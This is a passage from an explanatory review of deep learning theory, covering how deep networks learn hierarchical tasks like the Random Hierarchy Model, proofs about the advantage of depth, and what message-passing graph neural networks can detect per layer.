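Cagnetta and colleagues counted a task as learned when a network's error on new inputs fell below a tenth of the error from guessing. The number of training examples needed grew as n_c · m^L across different vocabularies, numbers of synonyms and depths. The formula describes this growth, not the exact number of examples any one network needs.

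They also found that the network learned all the levels at the same training-set size, although one might expect a network to learn edges from a few photographs and cars only from many. The derivation suggests that this is because the lowest level, which is furthest from the label and has the weakest statistical link to it, needs the most data. Once the network has grouped the level-1 synonyms, it faces the same problem with one level fewer, which requires only 8 × 8² = 512 examples, so a training set large enough for the lowest level is large enough for the rest. This result concerns the amount of data needed, not the order in which layers settle during training, which Zeiler and Fergus observed.

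Cagnetta and colleagues showed mathematically that one step of training can make a two-layer network that receives a single string respond the same way to all synonyms. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that deep convolutional networks can learn the whole hierarchy.

As a rough check against real data, Cagnetta and colleagues applied the formula to CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, it predicts that a network needs about 1,000 to 30,000 examples, which is comparable to what modern networks need. But nobody has measured the number of levels or synonyms in photographs. With four levels instead of three, the upper end would be about 500,000, so the agreement is weak evidence that photographs have this structure.

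### Three ways to make learning fail

Networks with only two layers did not learn the task efficiently. Even in the simplest case, with two levels of hierarchy and four symbols per input, the number of examples they needed grew in proportion to the number of possible inputs, and was a substantial fraction of it.

Cagnetta and colleagues also trained deep networks in the "lazy" regime, where the starting weights are scaled so that training barely changes the features in each layer. The amount of data these networks needed grew exponentially with input length, even when their filters matched the hierarchy. So on this task, the advantage of depth comes from the features learned in training, not just from stacking layers.

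In the last case, the researchers changed the data, choosing rules that make every string equally common in every class, at every level. A simple example is deciding whether a row of zeros and ones contains an even number of ones, where knowing only part of the row reveals nothing about the answer. The data still had a hierarchy, and the networks had the right design for it. But they did little better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, especially with vocabularies of more than two symbols.

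Even when a network matches the hierarchy of its task, the simple features therefore also have to be informative on their own. Photographs probably often meet this condition, since a wheel makes a car more likely whatever surrounds it. But if a concept depends only on how its parts are combined, and no part is informative on its own, these results suggest that the concept would be hard to learn with ordinary training.

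### Features that can move

In the original model, moving a symbol by one position usually changes the meaning of the input, whereas a photograph of a dog still shows a dog if an eye shifts slightly. *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data* (Tomasini and Wyart, 2024) adds this tolerance by surrounding the features with blanks. Each feature sits in a small patch with s₀ blank positions, and its place in the patch does not affect the class. Each blank produces only more blanks at the next level down.

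A network now has to ignore both small shifts and exchanges of synonyms, since neither changes the class. Tomasini and Wyart found that it learned to ignore both at the same training-set size. This makes sense if it learns both from the same statistics, because a shifted string has the same relation to the class as the original.

They offer this to explain an earlier finding that, on CIFAR-10 photographs, networks that respond less to small smooth distortions of an image also make fewer errors. In the artificial data, tolerance of shifts goes with accuracy because both appear when the network learns the hierarchy. So here the two senses of "higher", more invariant and composed from earlier features, go together. That the same thing explains the pattern in photographs remains a conjecture.

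The blanks also make the task harder to learn. Because a convolutional network shares weights across positions, it needs about (s₀ + 1)² times as many examples, however many levels there are. A network with the same local connections but separate weights at each position needs about (s₀ + 1)^L times as many, where L is the number of levels. With three blanks per feature and four levels, the factors are 16 and 256.

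### Learning the hierarchy without labels

Many current models learn by predicting missing or damaged parts of their input instead of a class label. Diffusion models, for example, learn to remove noise from data and can then generate new data from pure noise. In *How compositional generalization and creativity improve as diffusion models are trained*, Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model on strings from the Random Hierarchy Model and checked whether the strings it generated obeyed the rules at each level.

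This time the model learned the lower levels from less data than the higher ones. The number of examples needed for level l grew as m^(l+1), so each further level took about m times as much data. With an intermediate amount of data, the model produced strings whose neighbouring symbols fitted together but which broke the higher-level rules.

The difference comes from the training signal. A classifier learns from the label at the top of the hierarchy, so the lowest level has the weakest link to its signal. A diffusion model learns from the relationships between symbols, which are strongest between neighbours and weaker between symbols whose shared feature is higher in the hierarchy.

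The network was a U-Net, with an encoder that compresses the input and a decoder that expands it. As training data increased, deeper encoder layers became insensitive to swapping synonyms at successively higher levels. The decoder layers then regained this sensitivity one level at a time, since the output has to contain specific symbols. The model's output began to follow the rules at a given level just when the model became insensitive to synonyms one level below. This timing supports the idea that the network builds each level from the one below. The decoder is harder to interpret because direct links from the encoder can supply the missing detail.

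Favero and colleagues looked for the same stages in natural data. After about a billion tokens, a language diffusion model trained on web text formed sensible short phrases but not coherent sentences. Its text became coherent over longer distances after ten billion. An image model trained on ImageNet first produced textures, then parts of objects and finally whole scenes. To measure this, they passed real and generated images through a ResNet-18 and compared the activations. As the image model trained, the activations became similar in the early layers first and in the deeper layers later.

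This shows that the image model learns small-scale structure before large-scale structure. It doesn't show that the model's layers form a hierarchy, because the layers that Favero and colleagues compared belong to a different network. In his doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), Favero reports another indirect test. The theory predicts an abrupt change during generation, and one appeared in experiments on both images and text.

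The amount of data needed also depends on what the network has to predict. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (2026) considers models that predict their own internal features instead of the original symbols. A clustering algorithm that works this way can recover every level below the top from about m³ examples, up to logarithmic factors, no matter how many levels there are.

### Transformers and convolutional networks

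*Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers and convolutional networks on a task closer to language modelling, in which the network predicts the last symbol of a string from all the others. Both learned in stages, using longer and longer stretches of the string. But the data required to reach level l grew as m^(2l+1) for transformers and m^(l+2) for convolutional networks. With six synonyms (m = 6), each further level requires 36 times as much data for a transformer and six times as much for a convolutional network.

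Weight sharing seems to be responsible again. A convolutional network that learns to recognise a feature near the end of the string can recognise it everywhere, and can then use features instead of symbols to learn the next level. In a test of this explanation, networks with local connections but no shared weights kept up with the convolutional networks for the first two stages, then slowed to the pace of the transformers.

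They also tested what the transformer's last layer represents, either by replacing one hidden feature with another or by keeping the feature and changing the symbols it produced. As training progressed, the activations became sensitive to features at higher and higher levels, but changed little when only the symbols changed. The transformer had therefore learned the hidden features, although a test of the last layer can't show whether it computed them in order.

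Two papers from November 2026 examine the layers of transformers similar to GPT-2. In *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, the model had enough layers for a five-level hierarchy, and the way its activations persisted from one position to the next reflected the hidden tree. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* found that only the first layers contributed early in training, when the model relied on pairs and triples of neighbouring symbols. Later in training, the middle layers held the most abstract information, and the second half of the network refined the prediction of the next symbol.

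This resembles the pattern in DeepSeek-V3, where the central layers depend least on wording. Here, though, the researchers know which features are abstract, so they don't have to rely on paraphrases. They have not yet studied how the transformer encodes those features. The results also mean that later layers need not hold more abstract features in a model that outputs symbols, even when the data are perfectly hierarchical.

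### What the rules leave out

The original model fixes the shape of the tree. Every feature produces exactly s others, so the first s symbols always belong together, as do the next s. In a real sentence, by contrast, the reader has to work out which words form a phrase. The model's rules are also unambiguous, whereas in English "the complex houses" can be a noun phrase or, in "the complex houses families", a subject and a verb.

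In *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics*, Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart (2026) removed both restrictions by letting each feature produce either two or three others. The symbols "abc" could come from one feature, or "ab" could come from one feature and "c" could begin the next. A network has to find the boundaries as well as the features, and sometimes it needs the wider context to do so.

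Parley and colleagues devised an algorithm that learns such rules by grouping strings with similar links to the class, one level at a time. The number of examples it needs grows as a power of the number of rules and the size of the vocabulary, not exponentially with the length of the sentence. The number of examples that convolutional networks and transformers needed grew as predicted. The success of the original experiments therefore did not depend on the fixed tree. But every branch of these trees has the same number of levels, while a real sentence can have a single word next to a long clause.

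The basic model also makes all rules equally likely, whereas in real data some words and objects are far more common than others. *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) mentions an extension in which the frequencies of the rules at one level follow a power law, so a few rules are very common and many are rare. The rules are context-free, so what a feature turns into never depends on its neighbours. In a photograph, however, the same light falls on all the parts of a car, so their appearances are related.

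Das, Cagnetta and colleagues (2026) write in *What's in a Tree?* that the relevance of hierarchical models to realistic text remains underexplored. They built a language model that combines neighbouring words in a tree and learns the hidden features from data. With up to about eight tokens of context, it predicted the next token in simple children's stories about as well as large transformers, but with longer contexts it fell behind deep transformers. This could mean that a tree misses some long-range structure, though Das and colleagues point out that they may not have found the best way to train the model.

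Artificial data of this kind offer no shortcut, which may be their most important difference from natural data for the layered account. A network can't learn the Random Hierarchy Model from a reasonable number of examples without finding the hidden features, whereas it might recognise a car by the asphalt under it. Cagnetta and colleagues (2025) cite earlier research in which the training data fitted both a hierarchical and a non-hierarchical explanation. Neither transformers nor recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time, consistently learned the hierarchical one.

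*Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) compares hierarchical and non-hierarchical artificial sequences, which can help separate the effects of hierarchy from those of other patterns. Both kinds have the same vocabulary, segments and surface statistics, but only the hierarchical ones have a hidden variable that links the segments across the whole sequence.

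## What has been proved about depth and learned hierarchies

Deep networks learned the Random Hierarchy Model, the artificial task with a known tree of rules, while two-layer networks did not learn it efficiently. Such experiments cover only the networks and data they test. A proof can cover every network of a given kind, but so far proofs have done this only for tasks much simpler than those involving photographs or text.

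The claim that networks build complex concepts from simple ones involves three separate questions, and a theorem that answers one can leave the others open:

- Can a deep network represent a composed function with far fewer units than a shallow one?
- Does training find that representation?
- Do the layers of the trained network match the levels of the task?

### Representing a function with fewer units

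The tent function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to ½, then falls back to 0 as the input goes from ½ to 1. Two ReLU units can compute it:

t(x) = max(0, 2x) − max(0, 4x − 2)

If a second layer applies the same function to the result, the graph has two peaks, because the first layer's output covers the range from 0 to 1 twice. A third layer produces four peaks. Ten layers, with 20 units in total, produce 512 peaks and 1,023 bends. In a network with a single layer of ReLU units between input and output, each unit adds at most one bend, so the same graph requires at least 1,023 units.

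Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, proved a theorem about approximation based on this idea. For every positive whole number k, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units whose function cannot be approximated with an average error below 1/64 by any ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units. When k is 20, the deep network has 24,012 units, while a 20-layer network would need more than a million units to get below that error. The proof counts how often each function crosses the value ½. Extra layers can multiply the number of crossings, whereas extra units in a layer only add to it. A function with few crossings must miss many of the peaks of a function with many.

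*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this proves the advantage of depth for some explicit functions. Those functions oscillate wildly, and nothing suggests that recognising a car involves anything similar. *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks* (2015) used less steep functions, but compared only two-layer networks with three-layer ones.

One reason stronger results are scarce is that they are hard to prove. *Size and Depth Separation in Approximating Benign Functions with Neural Networks* (2021) considers functions that are not too steep and that a computer can evaluate efficiently. Proving that moderately sized networks with some fixed depth of six or more layers cannot approximate such a function would also prove limits on threshold circuits, an old goal of complexity theory. Such a proof would have to overcome a known obstacle, the natural-proofs barrier. The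 lack of such proofs is therefore little reason to think that shallow networks are good enough.

### A concept with two levels of parts

Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn (2019), in *Learning Hierarchically-Structured Concepts*, prove a smaller result that is closer to building the concept of a car from concepts like wheels. Suppose a car has ten parts and each part has ten pieces, with one input unit for each of the 100 pieces. Real inputs are noisy, so the car unit must respond if at least 80% of the parts have at least 80% of their pieces present. It must stay inactive unless at least 51% of the parts have at least 51% of their pieces present.

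| Input | Pieces present | Car unit |
|---|---|---|
| eight pieces from each of eight parts | 64 | must respond |
| five complete parts, plus five pieces from each of the other five | 75 | must stay inactive |

If the car unit takes its input directly from the pieces, it can only compare a weighted sum with a threshold. With equal weights, the sum is larger when the unit must stay inactive, so no threshold works. Unequal weights don't help, because one can choose the pieces with the smallest weights for the 64 and those with the largest for the 75. The 64 then have at most 64% of the total weight, and the 75 have at least 75%. A network with two layers can solve the problem by first detecting which parts are present and then counting them.

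The result depends on the tolerance for noise. If the car unit had to respond only when all 100 pieces were present, one layer would be enough. Lynch and Mallmann-Trenn also assume that a single unit represents each concept, and they ignore how the parts are arranged, so their concepts are compositional only in the looser sense. The result can be extended to more levels, but the extension requires an assumption about which units are active together, and they consider that assumption too strong.

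They also prove that a layered network can learn such concepts with a rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together. Training must present enough examples of the parts before the whole, so the learning is bottom-up by design.

### Learning one layer at a time

A network that can represent a function will not necessarily learn it. According to *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021), gradient training fails on a version of Telgarsky's function even in networks deep enough to represent it. Shallow networks can hardly do better than guessing on this function, so a deeper network has no partial solution to start from.

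The Random Hierarchy Model has been partly solved. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* proves that a convolutional network with L layers can learn an L-level version of the model from about m^L examples, where m is the number of synonyms for each feature. Cagnetta and colleagues had already reached the same figure through an approximate calculation and experiments. The proof also confirms that the lowest level needs the most data.

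The proof uses a simpler training procedure than ordinary backpropagation. The procedure first trains the layer nearest the input, without the later layers, to predict the class from the first string of symbols alone. It then keeps that layer fixed and trains the next one on its output in the same way. Each step is a standard regression problem with a single best solution, so training can't get stuck in a poor solution.

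In the earlier example, the first layer learns the probabilities of "car" and "boat" given the first string: 50% and 50% for pq or rr (feature A), 0% and 100% for qp or pr (B), and 100% and 0% for qq or rp (C). Synonyms therefore get the same output. Because the network is convolutional, it applies the same weights to the second string. For the input "pqqp", the second layer receives (50%, 50%) followed by (0%, 100%), and learns that this sequence means "car". If it receives (0%, 100%) twice, the answer is "boat".

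The researchers suggest that this kind of training works on other tasks too if three conditions hold:

1. **The simple parts carry some information about the label.** If every string were equally common in cars and boats, the first layer would have nothing to learn. Cagnetta and colleagues saw networks fail on data of this kind.
2. **The lower layer does not pick up structure that belongs higher up.** In the Random Hierarchy Model, the choice between pq and rr has no connection with the class once the feature A is fixed, so the lower layer can't mistake one kind of structure for the other.
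3. **Fitting the label produces features that later layers can use.** If A and B had the same probability of "car", the first layer would give them the same output, and no later layer could tell them apart.

These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary. Photographs probably often meet the first, but the second is more doubtful, because the parts of a real object share lighting, viewpoint and background.

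### Extra labels, fewer dimensions and joint training

In *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* (Daniely, 2026), the network does not have to discover the intermediate features, because each training image comes with all of its labels, such as "car", "wheel", "window", "dark area" and "curve". The labels are not marked as simple or complex. If each complex label is a simple function of labels at the level below, a residual network trained one layer at a time can learn all of them from a manageable number of examples.

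The hierarchy can be extremely deep, with far more levels than in earlier results of this kind. Some of these tasks would probably be impossible to learn without the intermediate labels, since the final label could depend on something like a cryptographic function.

Daniely suggests that the internet supplies such labels in practice, because people have described many things at many levels of detail, but he admits that a training image usually comes with only one of its correct labels. Intermediate labels can't be the whole explanation, since a scene classifier developed an aeroplane detector without any object labels.

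Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2025), in *The Computational Advantage of Depth*, explain that depth helps by dividing learning into a series of smaller and smaller searches. In one of their examples, the input is a list of d random numbers, and the answer depends only on a single number, h, which is computed from √d weighted sums of the inputs. A three-layer network first finds the weighted sums, then h, then the relation between h and the answer. When d is 10,000, the problem shrinks from 10,000 dimensions to 100 and then to one.

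The network needs on the order of d^1.5 examples, or a million in this case. Methods with features that stay fixed during training need about d², or 100 million, to learn even the simplest part of the function. Two-layer networks fall in between. The proof again assumes that the layers are trained separately. In simulations, networks with all layers trained together seemed to reduce the dimensions in the same way.

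Bruna (2026), in *The Multiscale Single-Index Model*, studies a target function with K layers. The first layer replaces every group of d inputs with one number, using the same weights for each group. Each later layer does the same to groups of d outputs from the layer before, until only one number is left. The paper proves that a network of the same design, with all its layers trained at once, can recover the weights of every layer from roughly d^(K−1) examples. With three layers and groups of 100, that is on the order of 10,000 examples for an input of a million numbers.

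Training must start from favourable random weights, but the chance of drawing them does not shrink as d grows. The proof also requires the lower features to give direct information about the output, much as strings do about the class in the Random Hierarchy Model. The main limitation is that each layer has only one filter, so the network never has to learn both a wheel detector and a window detector in the same layer.

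### When higher layers repair lower ones

Training one layer at a time works on the Random Hierarchy Model because the lower layers don't pick up structure from the higher levels. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, study tasks where they do. One example is the function

x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + 0.1(x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴ + x₃²)²

Ideally, a lower layer would learn x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴, and a higher layer would reuse this result to compute the rest. But a lower layer that trains alone fits the whole function as well as it can with terms up to the fourth power. The squared bracket contributes 0.1x₃⁴, so the layer might instead learn

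(x₁² + √0.1·x₃²)² + 2x₂⁴

This mixes x₃ into a feature that should depend only on x₁ and x₂. If the layer then stays fixed, every later layer has to build on the mistake.

When all the layers train together, the higher layer gradually accounts for the squared bracket. The lower layer can then no longer reduce the error by including x₃, so its feature moves back towards x₁⁴ + 2x₂⁴. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction. They prove that the error in a lower layer's features is proportional to the contribution of the first level that the network has not yet learned. If successive levels contribute 1, 0.1 and 0.01 to the output, learning the middle level reduces the error in the lowest features from around 0.1 to around 0.01.

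They saw something similar in real networks. They trained the first layer of an AlexNet alone for 80 epochs, until it stopped improving, then trained all the layers together for another 120, and the first-layer features improved again. In VGG and wide residual networks of moderate width, training one layer at a time stopped raising accuracy after about three layers, while joint training kept improving as more layers were added.

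This conflicts with a strictly bottom-up account, in which each layer finishes learning before the next one starts. The network still learns simple features first, but only roughly, and the complex features then help to correct them. Yosinski and colleagues' finding that neighbouring layers adapt to each other fits this well. Zeiler and Fergus saw lower layers settle within a few epochs, but their pictures might not have shown small later corrections.

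The theorem applies to unusual networks, whose units square their input instead of using ReLU, and it assumes a specialised form of gradient training. The number of layers has to grow more slowly than log log d, where d is the number of inputs. For a million inputs, log log d is about 2.6.

Each level must also contribute much less than the one before. Allen-Zhu and Li defend this assumption with results on CIFAR-10, where a network with two hidden layers classifies more than 75% of images correctly and adding an eighth layer to a seven-layer network raises accuracy by less than one percentage point.

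### A task that shallow networks cannot approximate

Most of these results show that deep networks succeed, without proving that shallow ones must fail. Ren, Wang and Lee (2026), in *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks*, prove both for the same task. Every input is +1 or −1. With eight inputs, the target is a weighted sum of these products:

- x₁x₂, x₃x₄, x₅x₆ and x₇x₈
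- x₁x₂x₃x₄ and x₅x₆x₇x₈
- x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇x₈

Each long product is the product of two shorter ones that also appear in the target, and the training procedure relies on this. In each layer, it tests every product of up to two inputs or features it has already found, keeps those that help to predict the target, and discards duplicates. With 64 inputs, there are 8,129 candidates per layer, compared with about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible products of the inputs. Seven layers are enough. If the target contained only the longest product, no candidate in the first layer would help to predict it, so the procedure would keep none of them.

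The other half of the proof concerns networks whose depth stays fixed as the number of inputs grows. If their units are smooth and their weights are not too large, they behave almost like polynomials that multiply only a few inputs at a time. But at least a third of the target, measured by its squared size, consists of products of √d or more inputs. A fixed-depth network of moderate width therefore has a substantial error, however it is trained.

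This result depends on the limits on units and weights. Without them, a single layer of 384 ReLU units could compute the 64-input function exactly. A product of signs depends only on how many of them are negative, which can be worked out from their sum, so the layer could add up the inputs of each product and apply a zigzag function to each sum. This doesn't show that training would find those weights.

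### Do the layers match the levels?

In the proof for the Random Hierarchy Model, each layer learns one level of the task. This match is partly an assumption, because the network has exactly as many layers as the task has levels, the researchers know the length of the strings in advance, and they train one layer for each level. Bruna's network also has the same design as the function it learns.

Daniely's network does not have the hierarchy's shape built in, and its layers do not match the levels one to one. Even in the most favourable case, with a thousand training examples, the theorem requires nearly 300 layers per level. A label at the next level is a simple function of the correct labels below it, but not necessarily of the network's uncertain scores for them. So after a layer first gets a label right, many more layers have to make the score more decisive before the next level can use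 it. Greff and colleagues give a similar account of residual networks, in which most blocks refine existing features and only a few steps introduce new ones.

Good performance alone would not guarantee a match either, because, as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, other networks might fit their target equally well with very different features in the lower layers. They prove that their training procedure avoids those networks.

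### What remains unproved

None of these results covers the ordinary case, where a standard network has many features per layer and all its layers are trained together from the final labels alone. Bruna's result covers joint training, but with only one feature per layer. Allen-Zhu and Li allow many features, but their result relies on a specialised network and training procedure. Ren and colleagues name end-to-end training and more standard designs as the next step for their result.

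It is also still a conjecture that shallow networks fail on the Random Hierarchy Model. They are expected to need about m^(s^L) examples, where m is the number of synonyms, s is the length of the strings and L is the number of levels. With eight synonyms, strings of length two and three levels, this is 8⁸, or nearly 17 million, compared with 8³ = 512 for a deep network, leaving aside constant factors. The July 2026 separation does not settle the conjecture, because it concerns products of signs rather than the Random Hierarchy Model.

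Another open problem is how a network could learn a tree whose shape is not given in advance. Parley and colleagues' experiments with strings of varying length suggest that this is possible, but the layer-by-layer proof depends on cutting the input in the right places. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* also leaves open how to combine its method with backward feature correction. Doing so could extend the proof to tasks where the lower layers start out with partly wrong features, which may well include recognising objects in photographs.

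## What each layer of a graph network can detect in principle

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are joined by edges. In a molecule, the nodes are atoms and the edges are chemical bonds. *Everybody Needs a Little HELP* (Jürß, Magister and colleagues, 2023) uses a dataset in which each graph is a Reddit thread. The nodes are users, and an edge joins two users if one replied to the other. The network has to tell question-and-answer threads from discussions using only the pattern of replies.

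Graph networks are useful for examining the layered account because researchers have worked out quite precisely what each layer can detect, whatever its weights. The account holds almost by definition in one respect, but some combinations are undetectable however many layers the network has.

### Message passing

Each node has a state, which is a list of numbers. At the input, the state describes only the node itself. For an atom it could be (1, 0, 0) for carbon, (0, 1, 0) for nitrogen and (0, 0, 1) for oxygen. Every layer then updates the states of all nodes at once. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, write the update of node v in layer k as two steps:

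aᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = AGGREGATE({hᵤ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ : u is a neighbour of v})

hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ = COMBINE(hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, aᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here hᵥ⁽ᵏ⁾ is the state of node v after layer k. AGGREGATE merges the neighbours' states into one list of numbers. The order of the neighbours can't affect the result, since a graph doesn't order them. COMBINE, usually a small network with learned weights, merges this list with the node's own previous state. All nodes use the same weights, much as a convolution uses the same filter everywhere in an image, so one network can process graphs of any size.

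AGGREGATE is often a sum, an average or a maximum, and the choice affects which neighbourhoods a layer can tell apart. For an atom bonded to one carbon and two oxygens, the sum is (1, 0, 2) and the maximum is (1, 0, 1), which would be the same with only one oxygen. An average can't distinguish one carbon and one oxygen from two of each. Xu and colleagues prove that a sum can preserve which states occur among the neighbours and how often, if the network first transforms the states suitably.

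To make one prediction for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule causes mutations, the network pools the final states of all the nodes, for example by adding them up, and computes the prediction from the result.

### A nitro group in two layers

A nitro group is a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens and to the rest of the molecule. Xuanyuan, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) note in *Global Concept-Based Interpretability for Graph Neural Networks via Neuron Analysis* that nitro groups together with carbon rings are a known sign that a molecule causes mutations. Two layers are enough to find the carbon attached to the nitro group.

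In the first layer, one unit could compute max(0, 3N + O − 4), where N is 1 if the atom is nitrogen and 0 otherwise, and O is the number of oxygens next to it. The unit outputs 3 + 2 − 4 = 1 for the nitrogen in a nitro group and 0 for a nitrogen with a single oxygen. Any other atom would need at least five oxygens next to it to activate the unit, but atoms in these molecules have at most four neighbours.

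In the second layer, a unit could compute max(0, 4C + n − 4), where C is 1 if the atom is carbon and n is the sum of the first unit's activations over the atom's neighbours. A carbon next to one nitro group gives 4 + 1 − 4 = 1, a carbon next to two gives 2, and a carbon next to none gives 0. The sum of this unit's activations over the molecule is the number of nitro groups attached to carbons.

This is composition in the strict sense, because the second unit uses the output of the first and would stay inactive if the same atoms were bonded in a different order.

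After k layers, a node's state can depend only on nodes up to k steps away. In nitrobenzene, a nitro group on a ring of six carbons, the carbon opposite the nitro group is five bonds from the oxygens, so their presence can't affect its state until the fifth layer. *The Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (Barceló, Kostylev and colleagues, 2020) uses this limit in a short proof. If the last node in a chain of five red nodes is recoloured green, the first node's final state in a three-layer network stays the same, because the two nodes are four steps apart. That state therefore can't show whether the graph contains a green node, and the same is true for a deeper network on a long enough chain.

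The limit resembles the receptive field of a convolutional network, but the number of nodes it covers varies with the graph. Three steps from the middle of a long chain cover seven nodes. In a thread where everyone replied to the same person, two steps cover everyone.

### Statements inside statements

Barceló and colleagues describe exactly which features such networks can build. They consider statements about a node that start from its type and use "not", "and", and "has at least N neighbours such that …". The condition after "such that" is another statement, which can contain its own neighbour count. Logicians call this language graded modal logic. *Structural Preservation and the Logical Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) defines the depth of a statement as the largest number of neighbour counts nested inside one another.

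The property "is a carbon with at least one nitrogen neighbour that has at least two oxygen neighbours" has a depth of 2. So does "has at least ten neighbours that have no other neighbours", which could describe a user in a thread who answers many people who interact with no one else there.

To show that a network can evaluate any such statement, Barceló and colleagues give each part of it one number in the node's state. The number should be 1 if the part is true of the node and 0 if it is false. They use the function σ(z) = min(max(0, z), 1), a ReLU that stops at 1, and set the weights as follows:

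- "not A" is σ(1 − A)
- "A and B" is σ(A + B − 1)
- "at least N neighbours with A" is σ(ΣA − N + 1), where the sum runs over the neighbours

For the carbon that carries a nitro group, the numbers become correct one layer after another:

| Part of the statement | Calculation | Correct from layer |
|---|---|---|
| C, N, O: the atom's type | copied from the input | 0 |
| P: at least two neighbours are oxygen | σ(ΣO − 1) | 1 |
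| Q: a nitrogen with P | σ(N + P − 1) | 2 |
| R: at least one neighbour has Q | σ(ΣQ) | 3 |
| S: a carbon with R | σ(C + R − 1) | 4 |

This takes four layers instead of two because each "and" needs its own layer. If COMBINE is a network with several layers, it can do the counting and the "and" in the same step, so the number of message-passing layers only has to match the depth of the statement.

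Barceló and colleagues also prove a converse for first-order logic, a richer language with statements such as "there is a blue node somewhere in the graph". If a plain message-passing network can evaluate a first-order statement correctly on every graph, then graded modal logic can express that statement too. Networks can also detect some properties that first-order logic can't express. Grohe (2021), in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks*, gives the example of a node with twice as many neighbours of one type as of another, which graded modal logic can't express either. According to *The Correspondence Between Bounded Graph Neural Networks and Fragments of First-Order Logic* (2025), the match with graded modal logic is exact for standard networks with bounded aggregation, which count neighbours only up to a fixed limit.

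A global readout extends the language by adding a summary of all nodes to every update. Barceló and colleagues proved that networks with a readout can evaluate every statement in a larger logic called C², including "there is a blue node somewhere". They left open whether such networks can evaluate any first-order statements beyond C². Hauke and Wałęga (2025), in *Aggregate-Combine-Readout GNNs Are More Expressive Than Logic C2*, proved that they can.

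These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Barceló and colleagues trained networks on random graphs with artificial labels. For the statement "is red, and the graph contains a blue node", one layer with a global readout classified every node correctly. They then tried statements that count the nodes not connected to a given node, nested one, two or three deep. On new graphs of the same size as the training graphs, accuracy with global readouts was:

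| Depth of the statement | One layer | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| 3 | 76.2% | 79.9% | 80.2% |

More layers helped with the nested statements, as the layered account predicts. But adding layers beyond three brought no significant improvement, so the trained networks fell well short of what the theorem allows. On a real dataset of interacting proteins, the global readout did not help.

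### One ring or two triangles

The nitro example left out the carbon ring, which turns out to be the harder part. The difficulty comes from a procedure that Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman published in 1968 for testing whether two graphs have the same structure. Its simplest version, colour refinement, works like this:

1. Give every node a colour for its type. If all nodes are of the same type, they all start with the same colour.
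2. Give each node a new colour that stands for its old colour and the number of neighbours it has of each colour.
3. Repeat step 2 until it no longer splits any group of nodes that share a colour.
4. Compare how many nodes of each colour the two graphs have. If the numbers differ, so do the graphs.

In a chain of six identical nodes, the first round separates the two ends, which have one neighbour each, from the other four nodes. The second round separates the nodes next to the ends from the two in the middle, and later rounds separate no more nodes.

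The test can't tell a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if all the nodes start with the same colour. Every node in both graphs has exactly two neighbours, both of that colour, so the first round gives all twelve nodes the same new colour. Every later round does the same, and the test ends with six nodes of one colour in each graph.

A message-passing network cannot distinguish a ring of six nodes from two separate triangles if every node starts with the same state. Each node has two neighbours, so all twelve nodes receive the same sum and have identical states after every layer. Pooling adds six copies of that state for each graph, so both graphs produce the same output for any weights and any number of layers.

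Xu and colleagues prove that, in general, a message-passing network can't distinguish two graphs if the test can't. They also designed the Graph Isomorphism Network (GIN), which can match the test given enough layers. Grohe explains that two nodes have the same colour after t rounds exactly when they satisfy the same statements of graded modal logic up to depth t, and that a network with t layers can't distinguish such nodes. The distinctions made at layer t can therefore be nested at most t levels deep.

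The test fails to distinguish the ring from the two triangles because it follows paths outwards from a node without recording whether they return to the same place. Three steps around a triangle lead back to the starting node, but the test treats this the same as reaching a new node of the same kind. *Weisfeiler-Leman Indistinguishability of Graphons* (2021) cites a precise version of this. Colour refinement fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when every tree, meaning a connected pattern without a closed loop, fits onto both graphs in the same number of ways. A pattern fits if its edges fall on edges of the graph, and different nodes of the pattern may land on the same node. A single edge fits onto the ring and onto the two triangles in 12 ways each, and a chain of three nodes fits onto each in 24 ways. A triangle, which is not a tree, fits onto the two triangles in 12 ways and onto the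 ring in none.

For the same reason, message passing can't count the separate pieces of a graph when all nodes start out identical, as *A Short Tutorial on The Weisfeiler-Lehman Test And Its Variants* (2022) points out. A global readout can't distinguish the ring from the triangles either, since the summary of all nodes is the same for both.

The limit may rarely matter in practice. *Attacking Graph Neural Networks with Bit Flips* (2023) notes that the test can distinguish most graphs in common benchmark datasets. Real molecules contain several types of atom, and their carbons differ in how many neighbours they have. These differences give a network indirect evidence of a ring. In a trained network, Xuanyuan and colleagues found a unit that responds to carbon rings.

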